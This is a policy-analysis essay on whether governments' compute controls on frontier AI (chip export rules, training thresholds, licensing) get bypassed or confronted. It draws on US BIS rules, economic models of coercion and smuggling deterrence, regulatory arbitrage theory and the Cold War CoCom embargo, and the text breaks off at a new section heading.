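# Will controls on frontier AI be bypassed rather than confronted?

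## The controls and the ways of getting round them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them in the United States, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete from China. Training one takes a very large amount of computing power, or compute, which comes from thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre. Governments that want to influence who builds these models have mostly focused on the hardware. They restrict sales of the chips, ask for reports on large clusters of them, or attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They could also require licences for developers and models.

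A company or state that dislikes such a control can still comply with it. It can also confront the control by contesting it openly, whether by suing, lobbying, retaliating, bargaining or declaring that it will not obey. Or it can bypass the control by getting the controlled result without permission and without challenging the rule. Confrontation tends to end in a visible outcome, such as a repeal or a court ruling, but a bypassed rule can stay formally in force for years while achieving less and less.

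### Where the supply chain narrows

A chokepoint is a stage of production or supply with so few providers that whoever controls it can deny others access. AI chip production has several chokepoints in sequence.

Chip production begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can print with it. Foundries buy those machines and manufacture chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that TSMC makes the H200, an AI chip at the centre of recent trade disputes. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix of South Korea leads that market, and Samsung and the American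 company Micron supply most of the rest.

Nvidia, an American company that owns no foundry, dominates chip design. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for one quarter, 106 per cent more than a year earlier, at a gross margin of 75 per cent. A margin that high would be hard to keep if customers had an equally good alternative. The last stage, data centres, is the least concentrated. Amazon runs the largest cloud business, but Microsoft, Google and many smaller companies in many countries also rent out AI chips.

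This uneven concentration means that a control can work well where chips are made but poorly once they have been distributed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that tracking new chips as they leave a few factories is considerably easier than tracking chips that sellers have already distributed. Most AI computing performance is still in relatively few large data centres, which makes enforcement easier, but Barnett expects the hardware to spread unless governments intervene. Smuggling and renting both happen at the later stage, usually after a lawful first sale.

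### Measuring compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why regulators like to target compute. Training runs can be detected because they need physical infrastructure and a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips. Compute can also be measured, so a law can set a numerical threshold. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to detect, restrict or measure.

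The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total computation done, and FLOP per second measures speed. Nvidia's H100, which became the industry's standard reference chip, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of that peak, a plausible figure for a large run. The cluster then performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

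Since chips differ, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. An H200 counts as one H100e, and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15. The conversion leaves out memory. The H20 moves data to and from its memory faster than an H100 does, which helps when running a finished model, and the US government considered this when it restricted the chip in April 2025. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the new licence requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. An H100e count therefore indicates fairly well how much training a country can do, but less well how many users it can serve.

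### Three families of control

Export controls forbid companies to send listed goods to certain destinations or users without a licence. American controls apply to chips and chipmaking equipment, including ASML's EUV machines. They can also cover foreign-made goods whose makers used American software or tools, so the US government can restrict what a foundry in Taiwan ships to China.

Training thresholds and cluster reporting rules cover how people use chips they already have. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. A US executive order of October 2023 required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second if they also had fast internal networking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On the arithmetic above, 10²⁰ operations per second is about 100,000 H100s,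 so a cluster a tenth that size would cross the EU threshold in a month but would have been too small for the US reporting requirement. Ansari adds that these rules relied on figures the companies reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Barnett describes a far stricter version, in which states would prohibit training runs above a threshold and move every cluster over a certain size into monitored data centres.

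Governments can license developers or models, so that building, releasing or exporting a model requires permission. The United States adopted a licensing requirement in January 2025, in what became known as the AI diffusion rule. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it controlled exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, starting with those that took 10²⁶ operations or more to train. The government withdrew the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked, but there is reason for doubt. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could instead license developers before training starts, as it licenses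 banks, but it would still need a way to detect unlicensed developers.

### US chip controls since 2022

Most of the evidence on how controls are bypassed comes from the American chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers them.

- 7 October 2022: BIS begins to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
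- 25 October 2023: BIS (2023) publishes revisions that tighten the 2022 rules, in effect from 17 November.
- 15 January 2025: BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets up worldwide chip licensing and the control on model weights.
- 9 April 2025: the government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- 13 May 2025: BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) ends enforcement two days before the compliance date.
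- 14 July 2025: Nvidia announces that the government will license the H20 after all, Verdict reports.
- 15 January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opens H200 sales to China to case-by-case review, in place of a presumption of denial.
- 31 May 2026: BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that sales to Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence wherever those companies are.
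- 16 November 2026: BIS files an interim final rule on remote access to chips in data centres abroad, in force three days later.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China, after $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes a long-term expansion of the controls, "albeit in fits and starts". This uneven progress can confuse exporters, and confusion can open gaps in the controls, as clever workarounds can. Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company, even to its offices in another country. The diffusion rule moved that requirement for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations. When BIS then stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, exporters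 asked whether the older requirement had gone with it. BIS answered a year later that it had not, and did not formally remove most of the diffusion rule until November 2026.

### Evasion, avoidance, substitution and confrontation

Bypass takes several forms, and the differences between them matter because a government needs different tools against each.

Evasion is bypass that breaks the law. In the chip trade it often means diversion, which is sending lawfully sold goods on to a forbidden user or destination. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says only that some of the chips may have gone to China. If they did, and no licence covered them, that was evasion.

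Avoidance keeps to the letter of the law. A Chinese developer that cannot buy a chip can rent time on the same chip in a third country over the internet, so only data crosses the Chinese border. BIS (2026) said the purpose of the November rule was to close this route. The line between avoidance and evasion is open to argument. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements "contestable".

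Substitution means that the controlled party turns to another input or method. Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, long complained that the controls would encourage such alternatives and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but Beijing's behaviour has been largely consistent with the argument. According to AsiaOne, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the Chinese authorities, who want less dependence on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Better training methods also substitute know-how for chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

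The diffusion rule is an example of confrontation. American industry and allied governments openly protested against it, and BIS dropped it in May 2025. It is hard to say how much the protests contributed, because a new administration that disliked the rule had taken office in the meantime. But the administration's stated reasons, that the rule burdened American companies and offended countries placed in its second tier, were close to the protesters' own.

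One actor can do several of these things at once. The Star's *Nvidia faces US$5.5bill charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (2025) describes how Nvidia responded to the controls by designing chips that came as close as possible to the American limits, which is avoidance by the seller. Over the same years, Huang lobbied against the controls, including for months before the decision to license the H200. A Chinese developer might train on chips it bought before a ban, rent more abroad, and run the finished model on Huawei hardware. Counting only smuggled chips therefore underestimates bypass, and people who publicly fight a rule may not be obeying it in the meantime.

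### What counts as success

Leakage is the share of a control's intended effect that is lost to activity the control doesn't cover. How much leakage a control can have and still succeed depends on its aim, and people who argue over whether the chip controls "work" often have different aims in mind.

The most demanding aim is denial, which means that the other side never gets the capability. Barnett's proposed ban on large training runs needs something close to denial, because one large enough hidden cluster could produce the model the ban is meant to prevent. A less demanding aim is delay, so that the capability arrives later, perhaps after defences are ready. A third aim is a wider relative gap, which means that the controlling side stays further ahead than it would without the control. The last is visibility, and here the government may tolerate the activity if it can see who has the compute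 and what they do with it.

Official policy has moved among these aims. In 2023 BIS wrote of "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies" for its military, which is an aim of denial. The H200 rule of January 2026 allows sales but limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the volume shipped to American customers. BIS explained that the rule's conditions are meant to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, which is an aim about the gap. The rule also serves visibility by making applicants list certain remote users of the chips, including those in China or with Chinese parent companies.

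Suppose smugglers bring the 10,000 H100s from the earlier calculation into a country under a chip ban. If the ban was meant to deny that country any training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, it fails within about a month of the cluster starting up. If it was meant to maintain a wide gap, and the controlling side has a million H100e against the other's 100,000, the smuggled chips hardly weaken it, because the ratio only falls from ten to one to about nine to one. Smuggling does more damage to visibility, because smuggled chips often lack the formal records that would let investigators trace them. If a developer in that country instead rented 10,000 chips from a cloud company abroad, denial would fail just as completely, but the provider would have records of the customer's chip-hours and power draw. Ansari notes that cloud companies already collect such data for billing.

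Better training methods shorten the delay a control imposes. If a control holds a developer to a tenth of the compute it needs for some capability, and training efficiency improves threefold a year, the developer reaches that capability in about two years. If efficiency improves sixtyfold a year, it takes less than seven months. The gap between the developer and the leading side may not shrink, however, since the leading side can use the same methods on ten times as many chips.

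These standards can also conflict. Renting abroad gave Chinese developers compute that the export rules were meant to keep from them, but it also left records. A rule that blocks such rentals strengthens denial, but it reduces visibility if some customers then turn to smuggled chips.

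## Economic and political theory of when a control is avoided

Whether people comply with a control, bypass it or confront it depends largely on what they would lose by each option. Political scientists and economists have studied these losses for decades, mostly in finance and trade, and their work gives some idea of what to expect from controls on computing power.

### Hubs and the incentive to leave them

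*Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state comes to hold a chokepoint. Global networks of finance, communication and production tend to grow unequally. Newcomers prefer to connect to whoever already has many connections, since a service with many users is usually worth more to each of them, and firms at the centre learn faster because they see more business. Eventually a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Businesses built these hubs only for scale and low costs, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it politically, either to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence generally as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

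To use a hub, a state needs laws and agencies that can reach it. The United States and its allies could monitor and exclude banks through SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange transfers. The United States also monitored a great deal of internet traffic, but it had no legal means of making its internet companies cut other countries off. Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has too many sellers for any one state to control.

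By this reasoning, EUV lithography is a strong place for a control and rented computing power is a weak one. The theory fits chips imperfectly, though. Farrell and Newman's two detailed cases are financial messaging and the internet, where users gain from being on the same system as everyone else. ASML owes its position more to scale and accumulated know-how. Nvidia fits the theory better, because most AI developers already write for its software.

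When a state uses a hub as a weapon, it gives other states a reason to leave that hub. They may isolate themselves, build an alternative, or turn their own hubs against the stronger state. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers, and Farrell and Newman think this led Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Russia took an interest in payment systems without a central authority after Western governments threatened to exclude it from SWIFT. Farrell and Newman don't predict which strategy a target will choose. They argue that states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the disadvantages, and that American power would weaken faster if allies left than if rivals did, since allies own many of the other hubs. In the chip industry, these hubs include ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix.

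### How much a cut-off costs

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model the same problem economically. A dominant state, the hegemon, threatens to withhold inputs from foreign firms unless they do what it wants. A firm complies only if that costs it less than losing access, so the hegemon's power equals the gap between what the firm earns with the inputs and what it could earn without them. Their earlier paper, *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, traces such power to a state's ability to coordinate threats across many separate economic relationships. A cloud company in a third country might ignore a threat to its chip supply alone but comply if the threat also covered its software and banking.

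In the 2026 model, foreign governments anticipate the hegemon's threats. They subsidise domestic alternatives or restrict use of the hegemon's goods, so that refusing its demands will do them less harm. Each government ignores the effect on the others, and together they give up too much of the gain from sharing one large system. In the simplest version, which concerns payment systems, every country cuts itself off completely, and all of them are worse off than they would be with neither coercion nor defences against it. The hegemon can do better by committing in advance to limited coercion, because other countries then have less reason to leave.

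The model is about threats, and a firm under threat still has something to lose by building an alternative too openly. The chip controls differ because a Chinese developer that already faces a ban has no access left to protect.

The size of the gap depends on the elasticity of substitution, written here as s, which measures how readily buyers switch between inputs when relative prices change. At s = 2, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of one input reduces its use relative to the other by about 2 per cent. Suppose a developer can use a controlled chip at price p or an alternative at price q, and that its cost per unit of computing is

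c = (a·p^(1−s) + b·q^(1−s))^(1/(1−s)),

where a and b are fixed weights. The controlled chip's share of spending is the first term divided by the whole bracket. A cut-off is equivalent to raising p to infinity. If s is above 1, the first term then shrinks to nothing. With a controlled share of 80 per cent, the bracket falls to 0.2 of its former size and unit cost is multiplied by 0.2^(1/(1−s)). That is 5 times at s = 2 and about 1.5 times at s = 5. If s is 1 or less, cost goes to infinity and production stops, because the developer cannot do without the controlled chip at any price.

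The table applies the same formula to other values. All of them are illustrations rather than estimates for AI chips.

| Share of spending controlled | Cost multiplier at s = 1.5 | At s = 2 | At s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 3.2 |

Clayton and colleagues emphasise that the cost climbs steeply as control approaches 100 per cent. They estimate that the United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services that other countries import, and they use an elasticity of 1.78 for finance, against 6 for goods. On those figures, a fall in control from 90 to 80 per cent cuts the cost multiplier from about 19 to about 8. They conclude that a rival with a tenth of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the coercion.

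The same conclusion is less secure for a Chinese chipmaker with a tenth of the market, because the calculation assumes that the buyer is too small for its switching to move prices and that the alternative supplier can meet any extra demand. China is a very large buyer, and its chipmakers cannot expand freely without the machines that export controls also restrict. For some time after a cut-off, the true cost is probably higher than the formula gives.

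Elasticity usually grows with time. In the first month, a developer still has the same chips, software and contracts. Within a year or two, engineers can rewrite the software for another chip, and over a decade a country can build factories and train people to run them. Clayton and colleagues describe their measure as a medium-run one. They cite Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, who found that a 1 per cent change in tariffs moved trade by about 0.8 per cent within a year but by about 2 per cent in the long run. If something similar holds for chips, a control does the most harm soon after it starts, once buyers have used up their stockpiles, and less each year after that. In the illustration, raising s from 2 to 5 reduces the cost increase from fivefold to about 50 per cent.

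### What smuggling has to earn

The developer in the example would pay a good deal to avoid a fivefold increase in cost. If smugglers offer it as many controlled chips as it wants at 1.75 times the lawful price, then with s = 2 and an 80 per cent share, its unit cost rises to only about 1.5 times the original level. Both sides gain from the deal, and whether it happens depends on the risk to the smuggler.

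The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way of thinking about such risks in 1968. An offender compares the expected gain with the expected punishment. Let a smuggler buy a chip for 1 and resell it for R. If the authorities intercept the chip, the smuggler loses it and pays a penalty f. With an interception rate of i, the expected profit is

(1 − i)(R − 1) − i(1 + f) = (R − 1) − i(R + f).

Smuggling stops being profitable when the interception rate i reaches (R − 1)/(R + f). For R = 1.75 and f = 2, that is 0.75/3.75, or 20 per cent, so enforcers have to catch one shipment in five.

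The break-even rate depends heavily on the assumptions. If the resale price, R, is 3, enforcers must intercept 40 per cent. If the penalty, f, rises from 2 to 10 while R stays at 1.75, about 6 per cent is enough. Heavy penalties therefore reduce the interception rate a control needs, but only for people the enforcing state can reach. An American reseller risks prison, while a buyer in China may risk little beyond the shipment. If investigators trace the sale only after the smuggler has been paid, the smuggler keeps the profit on the chip and loses only f. With R at 1.75 and f at 2, the break-even rate then rises to 37.5 per cent.

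Enforcement also raises the price that smugglers can charge. When the authorities seize more chips, fewer reach buyers, which raises R and therefore the rate needed to deter the next smuggler. The effect is strongest where substitutes are poor, because buyers there will pay very high prices. A control on an irreplaceable input therefore does the most damage if it holds, but it also attracts the most determined smuggling.

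Lawful sales, by contrast, reduce the incentive to smuggle. The United States put a 25 per cent tariff on the H200s it agreed to let into China, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). If Chinese buyers could lawfully buy unlimited chips at 1.25 times the pre-tariff price, nobody would pay a smuggler 1.75 times that price for the same chip, and at R = 1.25 an interception rate of about 8 per cent would be enough to deter smuggling. A cap on volume weakens this effect, since buyers who miss out will still pay more. Resale premiums in actual smuggling cases are therefore important evidence.

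### Loopholes and the slow reply

Calculations about smuggling explain little about people who stay within the law. The usual account of what they do comes from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer. He describes regulatory arbitrage as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment, according to the abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010). Renting chips abroad fits this description well because the law long treated it very differently from buying them.

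Ordinary arbitrage, which means buying in one market and selling at a higher price in another, tends to close the price gap. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage can leave the gap open. The rule that created the gap remains, so the next person who finds a way around the rule can still profit.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) lists the constraints Fleischer identified that keep companies from engaging in regulatory arbitrage all the time: legal limits, transaction costs, professional and ethical restraints, and politics. Most of these weigh more on a large, visible company than on a small one. Nvidia has to consider its auditors, outside lawyers and reputation in Washington, while a newly formed reseller may have none of these. The riskier forms of bypass are therefore likely to move towards small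 intermediaries, even where the makers and end users of the goods are large companies.

Edward Kane, an economist who spent much of his career on bank regulation, described regulation as a repeating process, which he called a regulatory dialectic. A regulator imposes a rule, firms find ways round it, the regulator writes a new rule, and the firms start again. *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane, 2012) compares firms to children, who may disobey their parents' rules openly or look for loopholes. The mix of compliance, avoidance and evasion depends on how much they dislike the rule and on the relative cost of getting round it. Because avoidance is quick and new regulation is usually slow, the process never settles down. In *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, Kane says that for a rule to hold, circumventing it must cost more than the extra profit from doing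 so. He assumed that technology would, on average, lower that cost.

How quickly regulators and the firms they regulate adapt matters most when the technology is changing. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) starts from the hypothesis that bank managers adapt faster than their regulators, and reasons that rapid change can overwhelm traditional rules. AI has changed much faster than banking did in the 1970s. The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on remote access four years after the first chip controls.

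Delay can also make avoidance harder to reverse, which Kane illustrates with deposit insurance. The American government insures each depositor at each bank only up to a limit. A company called Promontory ran a network that split large deposits among many banks, so that one customer could get as much as $50 million of cover. More than 3,000 institutions had joined by 2012. Kane thought this volume gave the scheme something like squatters' rights, because authorities are reluctant to undo an innovation once many people rely on it. Cloud companies that built data centres abroad with Chinese customers in mind could make a similar claim.

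The weakness of Kane's theory is that it fits almost any history. Rules have loopholes and governments amend them, so a sequence of rule, loophole and amendment does little to confirm the theory. The claims about relative speed and costs are easier to test, and studies of banks have tried to measure the costs. Banks also differ from Chinese AI developers because they employ voters and donate to parties in the country that regulates them. This lets them shape the loopholes in advance, and Kane thought they often did.

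Chatham House argues that for AI, "any single point of control will be circumvented". It recommends adding compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers and limits on the use of finished models. The elasticity model supports a weaker claim, because a single control can last for years if the alternatives are poor enough, as they are for EUV machines. Extra controls make bypass harder if each one needs its own workaround, but a developer with a smuggled cluster in an uncooperative country avoids both the compute threshold and the cloud checks.

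### Scarcity and invention

A shortage can lead people to invent better alternatives, as well as switch to existing ones. Economists call this directed technical change, a theory that Daron Acemoglu did much to develop. A method that saves a scarce input is worth more because the input is expensive, but a tool that improves a plentiful input will sell more widely because the input has more users. If the plentiful input can easily replace the scarce one (a high elasticity of substitution), inventors mostly improve the plentiful one. Otherwise, they mostly find ways to use less of the scarce one. A developer short of Nvidia chips might therefore work on making domestic chips usable, or on getting more out of each unit of compute.

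The best-known test comes from the American Civil War. Before 1861 the Southern states supplied about three-quarters of Britain's raw cotton. The war cut that supply, and mills had to turn to Indian cotton, which was of lower quality and didn't suit their machines. W. Walker Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) uses British patent records to show that inventors shifted towards machinery that made Indian cotton easier to use. His price evidence is more convincing, since a patent may describe a machine that nobody wants. The price of Indian cotton relative to American returned to its pre-war level even though Indian cotton was now relatively more plentiful. Mills were evidently willing to pay for it, as one would expect if the new machines worked.

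Hanlon's study is good evidence that a supply shock can redirect invention within a few years, but weaker evidence that China can overcome a chip shortage through invention. Britain had the world's leading textile engineers, India was already growing cotton in quantity, and nobody was trying to stop Lancashire from getting machine tools. China has many capable engineers, but it has to recreate several of the most difficult machines in industry while other governments try to prevent it.

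Still, there are signs of redirection. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that American restrictions spurred domestic substitution, and argues that the restrictions may also have shaped the open models and shared software that developed in China. But both governments favoured open-source AI before the chip controls tightened, so some of that development would presumably have happened anyway.

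### When fighting costs less

The same cost reasoning implies that people will sometimes fight a control even when they could go round it. *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (Kane, 2011) treats avoidance and lobbying together as the response to regulation. Nvidia has used both against the chip controls.

Suppose that complying with a rule costs a company 100 and campaigning against it costs 10. If the company cannot bypass the rule, the campaign is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If the company can bypass the rule for 40, repeal would save it only 40, so the campaign needs a chance above 25 per cent. If bypass costs 8, the campaign is not worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed. Companies are therefore less likely to campaign against a rule they can bypass cheaply, and a government that closes the loopholes should expect more open opposition.

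A successful campaign against a control helps a company's competitors as much as the company itself, whereas a private workaround helps only the company that uses it. Small firms will therefore tend to leave campaigning to a large firm with a lot at stake, such as Nvidia. Evaders also have a reason to avoid a public fight, because it invites investigators to look at what they are doing.

Unlike a company, a government with a chokepoint of its own can retaliate, which may cost less than spending a decade building replacement factories. Clayton and colleagues find that almost all of China's economic power over other countries comes from manufacturing, but note that their broad categories may hide a high Chinese share of rare earths and other minerals that chipmaking needs. Confrontation is therefore most likely to come from Beijing, over the inputs that are hardest to smuggle or replace. These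 include EUV machines, which are enormous, few in number, and need their maker's technicians to keep running.

### Predictions

These theories lead to five predictions that the evidence on AI and on earlier controls could contradict.

1. Smuggling continues wherever enforcers intercept less than the break-even share. If resale premiums stay high, seizures stay rare and smuggling nevertheless dries up, the deterrence arithmetic is missing something important.
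2. Leakage is heaviest where there are many sellers, in finished chips and rented computing, and lightest at stages with one or two suppliers, such as EUV machines.
3. Smuggling and renting come first, and substitution grows over the following years. If Chinese chips do no larger a share of China's AI computing several years into the controls than they did at the start, elasticity has not risen as the theory expects.
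4. When a government closes a gap, users move to the nearest activity that the rule leaves out, and they do so faster than the government can write the next rule.
5. Open conflict comes mainly from parties for whom bypass is expensive or who have leverage of their own. Frequent lawsuits by small developers against rules they could easily get round would count against this.

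## The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc

The United States and its allies tried to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its partners through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which started meeting in Paris in January 1950 and closed in March 1994. The Soviet press denounced the embargo, but the Soviet government put most of its effort into getting round it. CoCom's history therefore shows how a determined state bypasses a technology control and what it gains.

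### Rules without a treaty

Most NATO countries and Japan belonged to CoCom, but no treaty bound them to its decisions. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. Each government promised to follow the group's unanimous decisions. The committee could not punish violators, though national courts could punish companies. When a member government broke the rules, the others complained in private.

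The members kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and one for dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Nearly all the arguments were about dual-use goods. The embargo grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception, which any other member could veto. Vetoes were rare. In 1977 the committee rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up 63 per cent of the 1977 total. Although the United States wanted the strictest embargo, it submitted about half the requests, probably because American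 companies led the world in computers.

Unanimity worked well where the members agreed. In its 1987 report *Balancing the National Interest*, a panel of the US National Academies wanted to keep the unanimity rule for adding items to the control list but drop it for removing them. The report's chapter "An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System" warned that a single objection could keep an item under control after the other members had stopped believing in the control, and that those members might then enforce it laxly.

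The members' commercial interests widened such gaps. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid and did only about $1.8 billion in trade with the East, which gave Washington strong leverage over its allies. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Labbé and van Ham write in *West European Approach Towards COCOM* that West European countries agreed that trade with the East was normal and desirable, and suspected the Americans of using CoCom to protect their own industry. In 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, and a French company took the contract.

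Some French semiconductor technology also went to Poland, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought it had probably helped Soviet chipmaking. American executives often accused foreign rivals of breaking the rules, but their evidence was mostly anecdotal. Rivalry also helped enforcement. West German and French officials said that companies had purely commercial reasons to watch their competitors for forbidden sales, and did so.

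According to the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a paper from the early 1980s, perhaps CoCom's greatest limitation was that it relied on exporters to report their own sales. It had few other ways of finding out about them. Buyers could also get comparable items from sources outside CoCom's control, a problem known as foreign availability. Sweden and Switzerland, for example, stayed out of CoCom but made some of the goods on its lists.

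### Cloning the IBM 360

The Soviet Union's most ambitious attempt at substitution was in computers. Its engineers had built a respectable large machine, the BESM-6, but Soviet industry struggled to make advanced computers in quantity. In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. A 1967 Soviet resolution made foreign computers part of a plan to increase production, a choice that Cappiello, following the historian Anne Fitzpatrick, calls the "Make-or-Take" decision. Five East European countries joined the project in 1969, when the planners apparently settled on IBM's design, according to a CIA study. The System/360 clones became known as Ryad.

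Copying had advantages. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing, explains that IBM had designed its machines for mass production, which was where Soviet industry was weakest. A shared design let several countries divide the work, and a compatible machine could run the many programs that IBM and its customers had already written.

But the programme ran late. *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a CIA memorandum from the 1970s, put it at least three years behind schedule and forecast no large-scale production for several more years. The first Ryad machines went into production in 1972, when IBM was already selling the successor to the 360. The planners had hoped for 35,000 working machines by 1980. *RYAD*, a post on an internet forum and so a weak source, puts the number installed at more than 15,000 and describes many as unreliable.

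Cloning also left Soviet designers dependent on IBM's later machines. In the mid-1970s the Soviet radio ministry, which was responsible for large computers, asked for technical documents on several models of IBM's newer System/370, and the KGB got the job of finding them. Substitution here also required evasion, because engineers who copied one generation needed stolen documents to copy the next.

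### What the spies collected

Western governments learned the scale of this collection from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. According to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), he began supplying photographs of KGB documents in 1981, about 4,000 in all. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) made many of the figures public. The report was unsigned, but the CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, who then ran the agency's analysis, wrote in a covering letter that the recipient might find "the graphics and style familiar".

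The Soviet Union had two programmes for acquiring foreign technology. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK) managed one of them. Weapons designers asked for particular documents or sample machines, and the commission passed approved requests to the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU) and other collectors. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases, a sum the Pentagon valued at $1.4 billion. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents. About 90 per cent of the documents collected each year were unclassified. According to the Soviet evaluations, papers on the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers about five years.

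The other programme bought equipment in bulk for factories. Over about a decade it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of it lawfully. American investigators identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in diversion. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, once had more than 75 firms. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven advanced VAX computers, which he had bought in the United States for dummy companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on the way.

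The claimed savings are somewhat suspect, because Soviet managers tended to exaggerate them to look useful and the Pentagon, which wanted tighter controls, had no reason to play them down. The collection figures are easier to believe, but Soviet military projects used only about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents collected.

Collectors also fully or partly met only about a third of their requests in any year. If every open request had a one-in-three chance of being met each year, the average wait would have been three years, and about 30 per cent of requests would still have been open after three years. The most tightly guarded items probably took longer.

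The National Academies' 1987 report *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* concluded that controls raised the cost of Western technology to the Soviet Union but rarely stopped a determined effort to get it. About 70 per cent of the items Soviet collectors sought and obtained were under some form of export control. That share was the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, although Western governments had tightened the rules in between.

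Intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology they bought illegally. By the earlier calculation for smugglers, if the resale price and the penalty were each twice the market price, enforcers would have had to intercept a quarter of all shipments to make the trade unprofitable. The share they actually intercepted is unknown.

### East Germany's front companies

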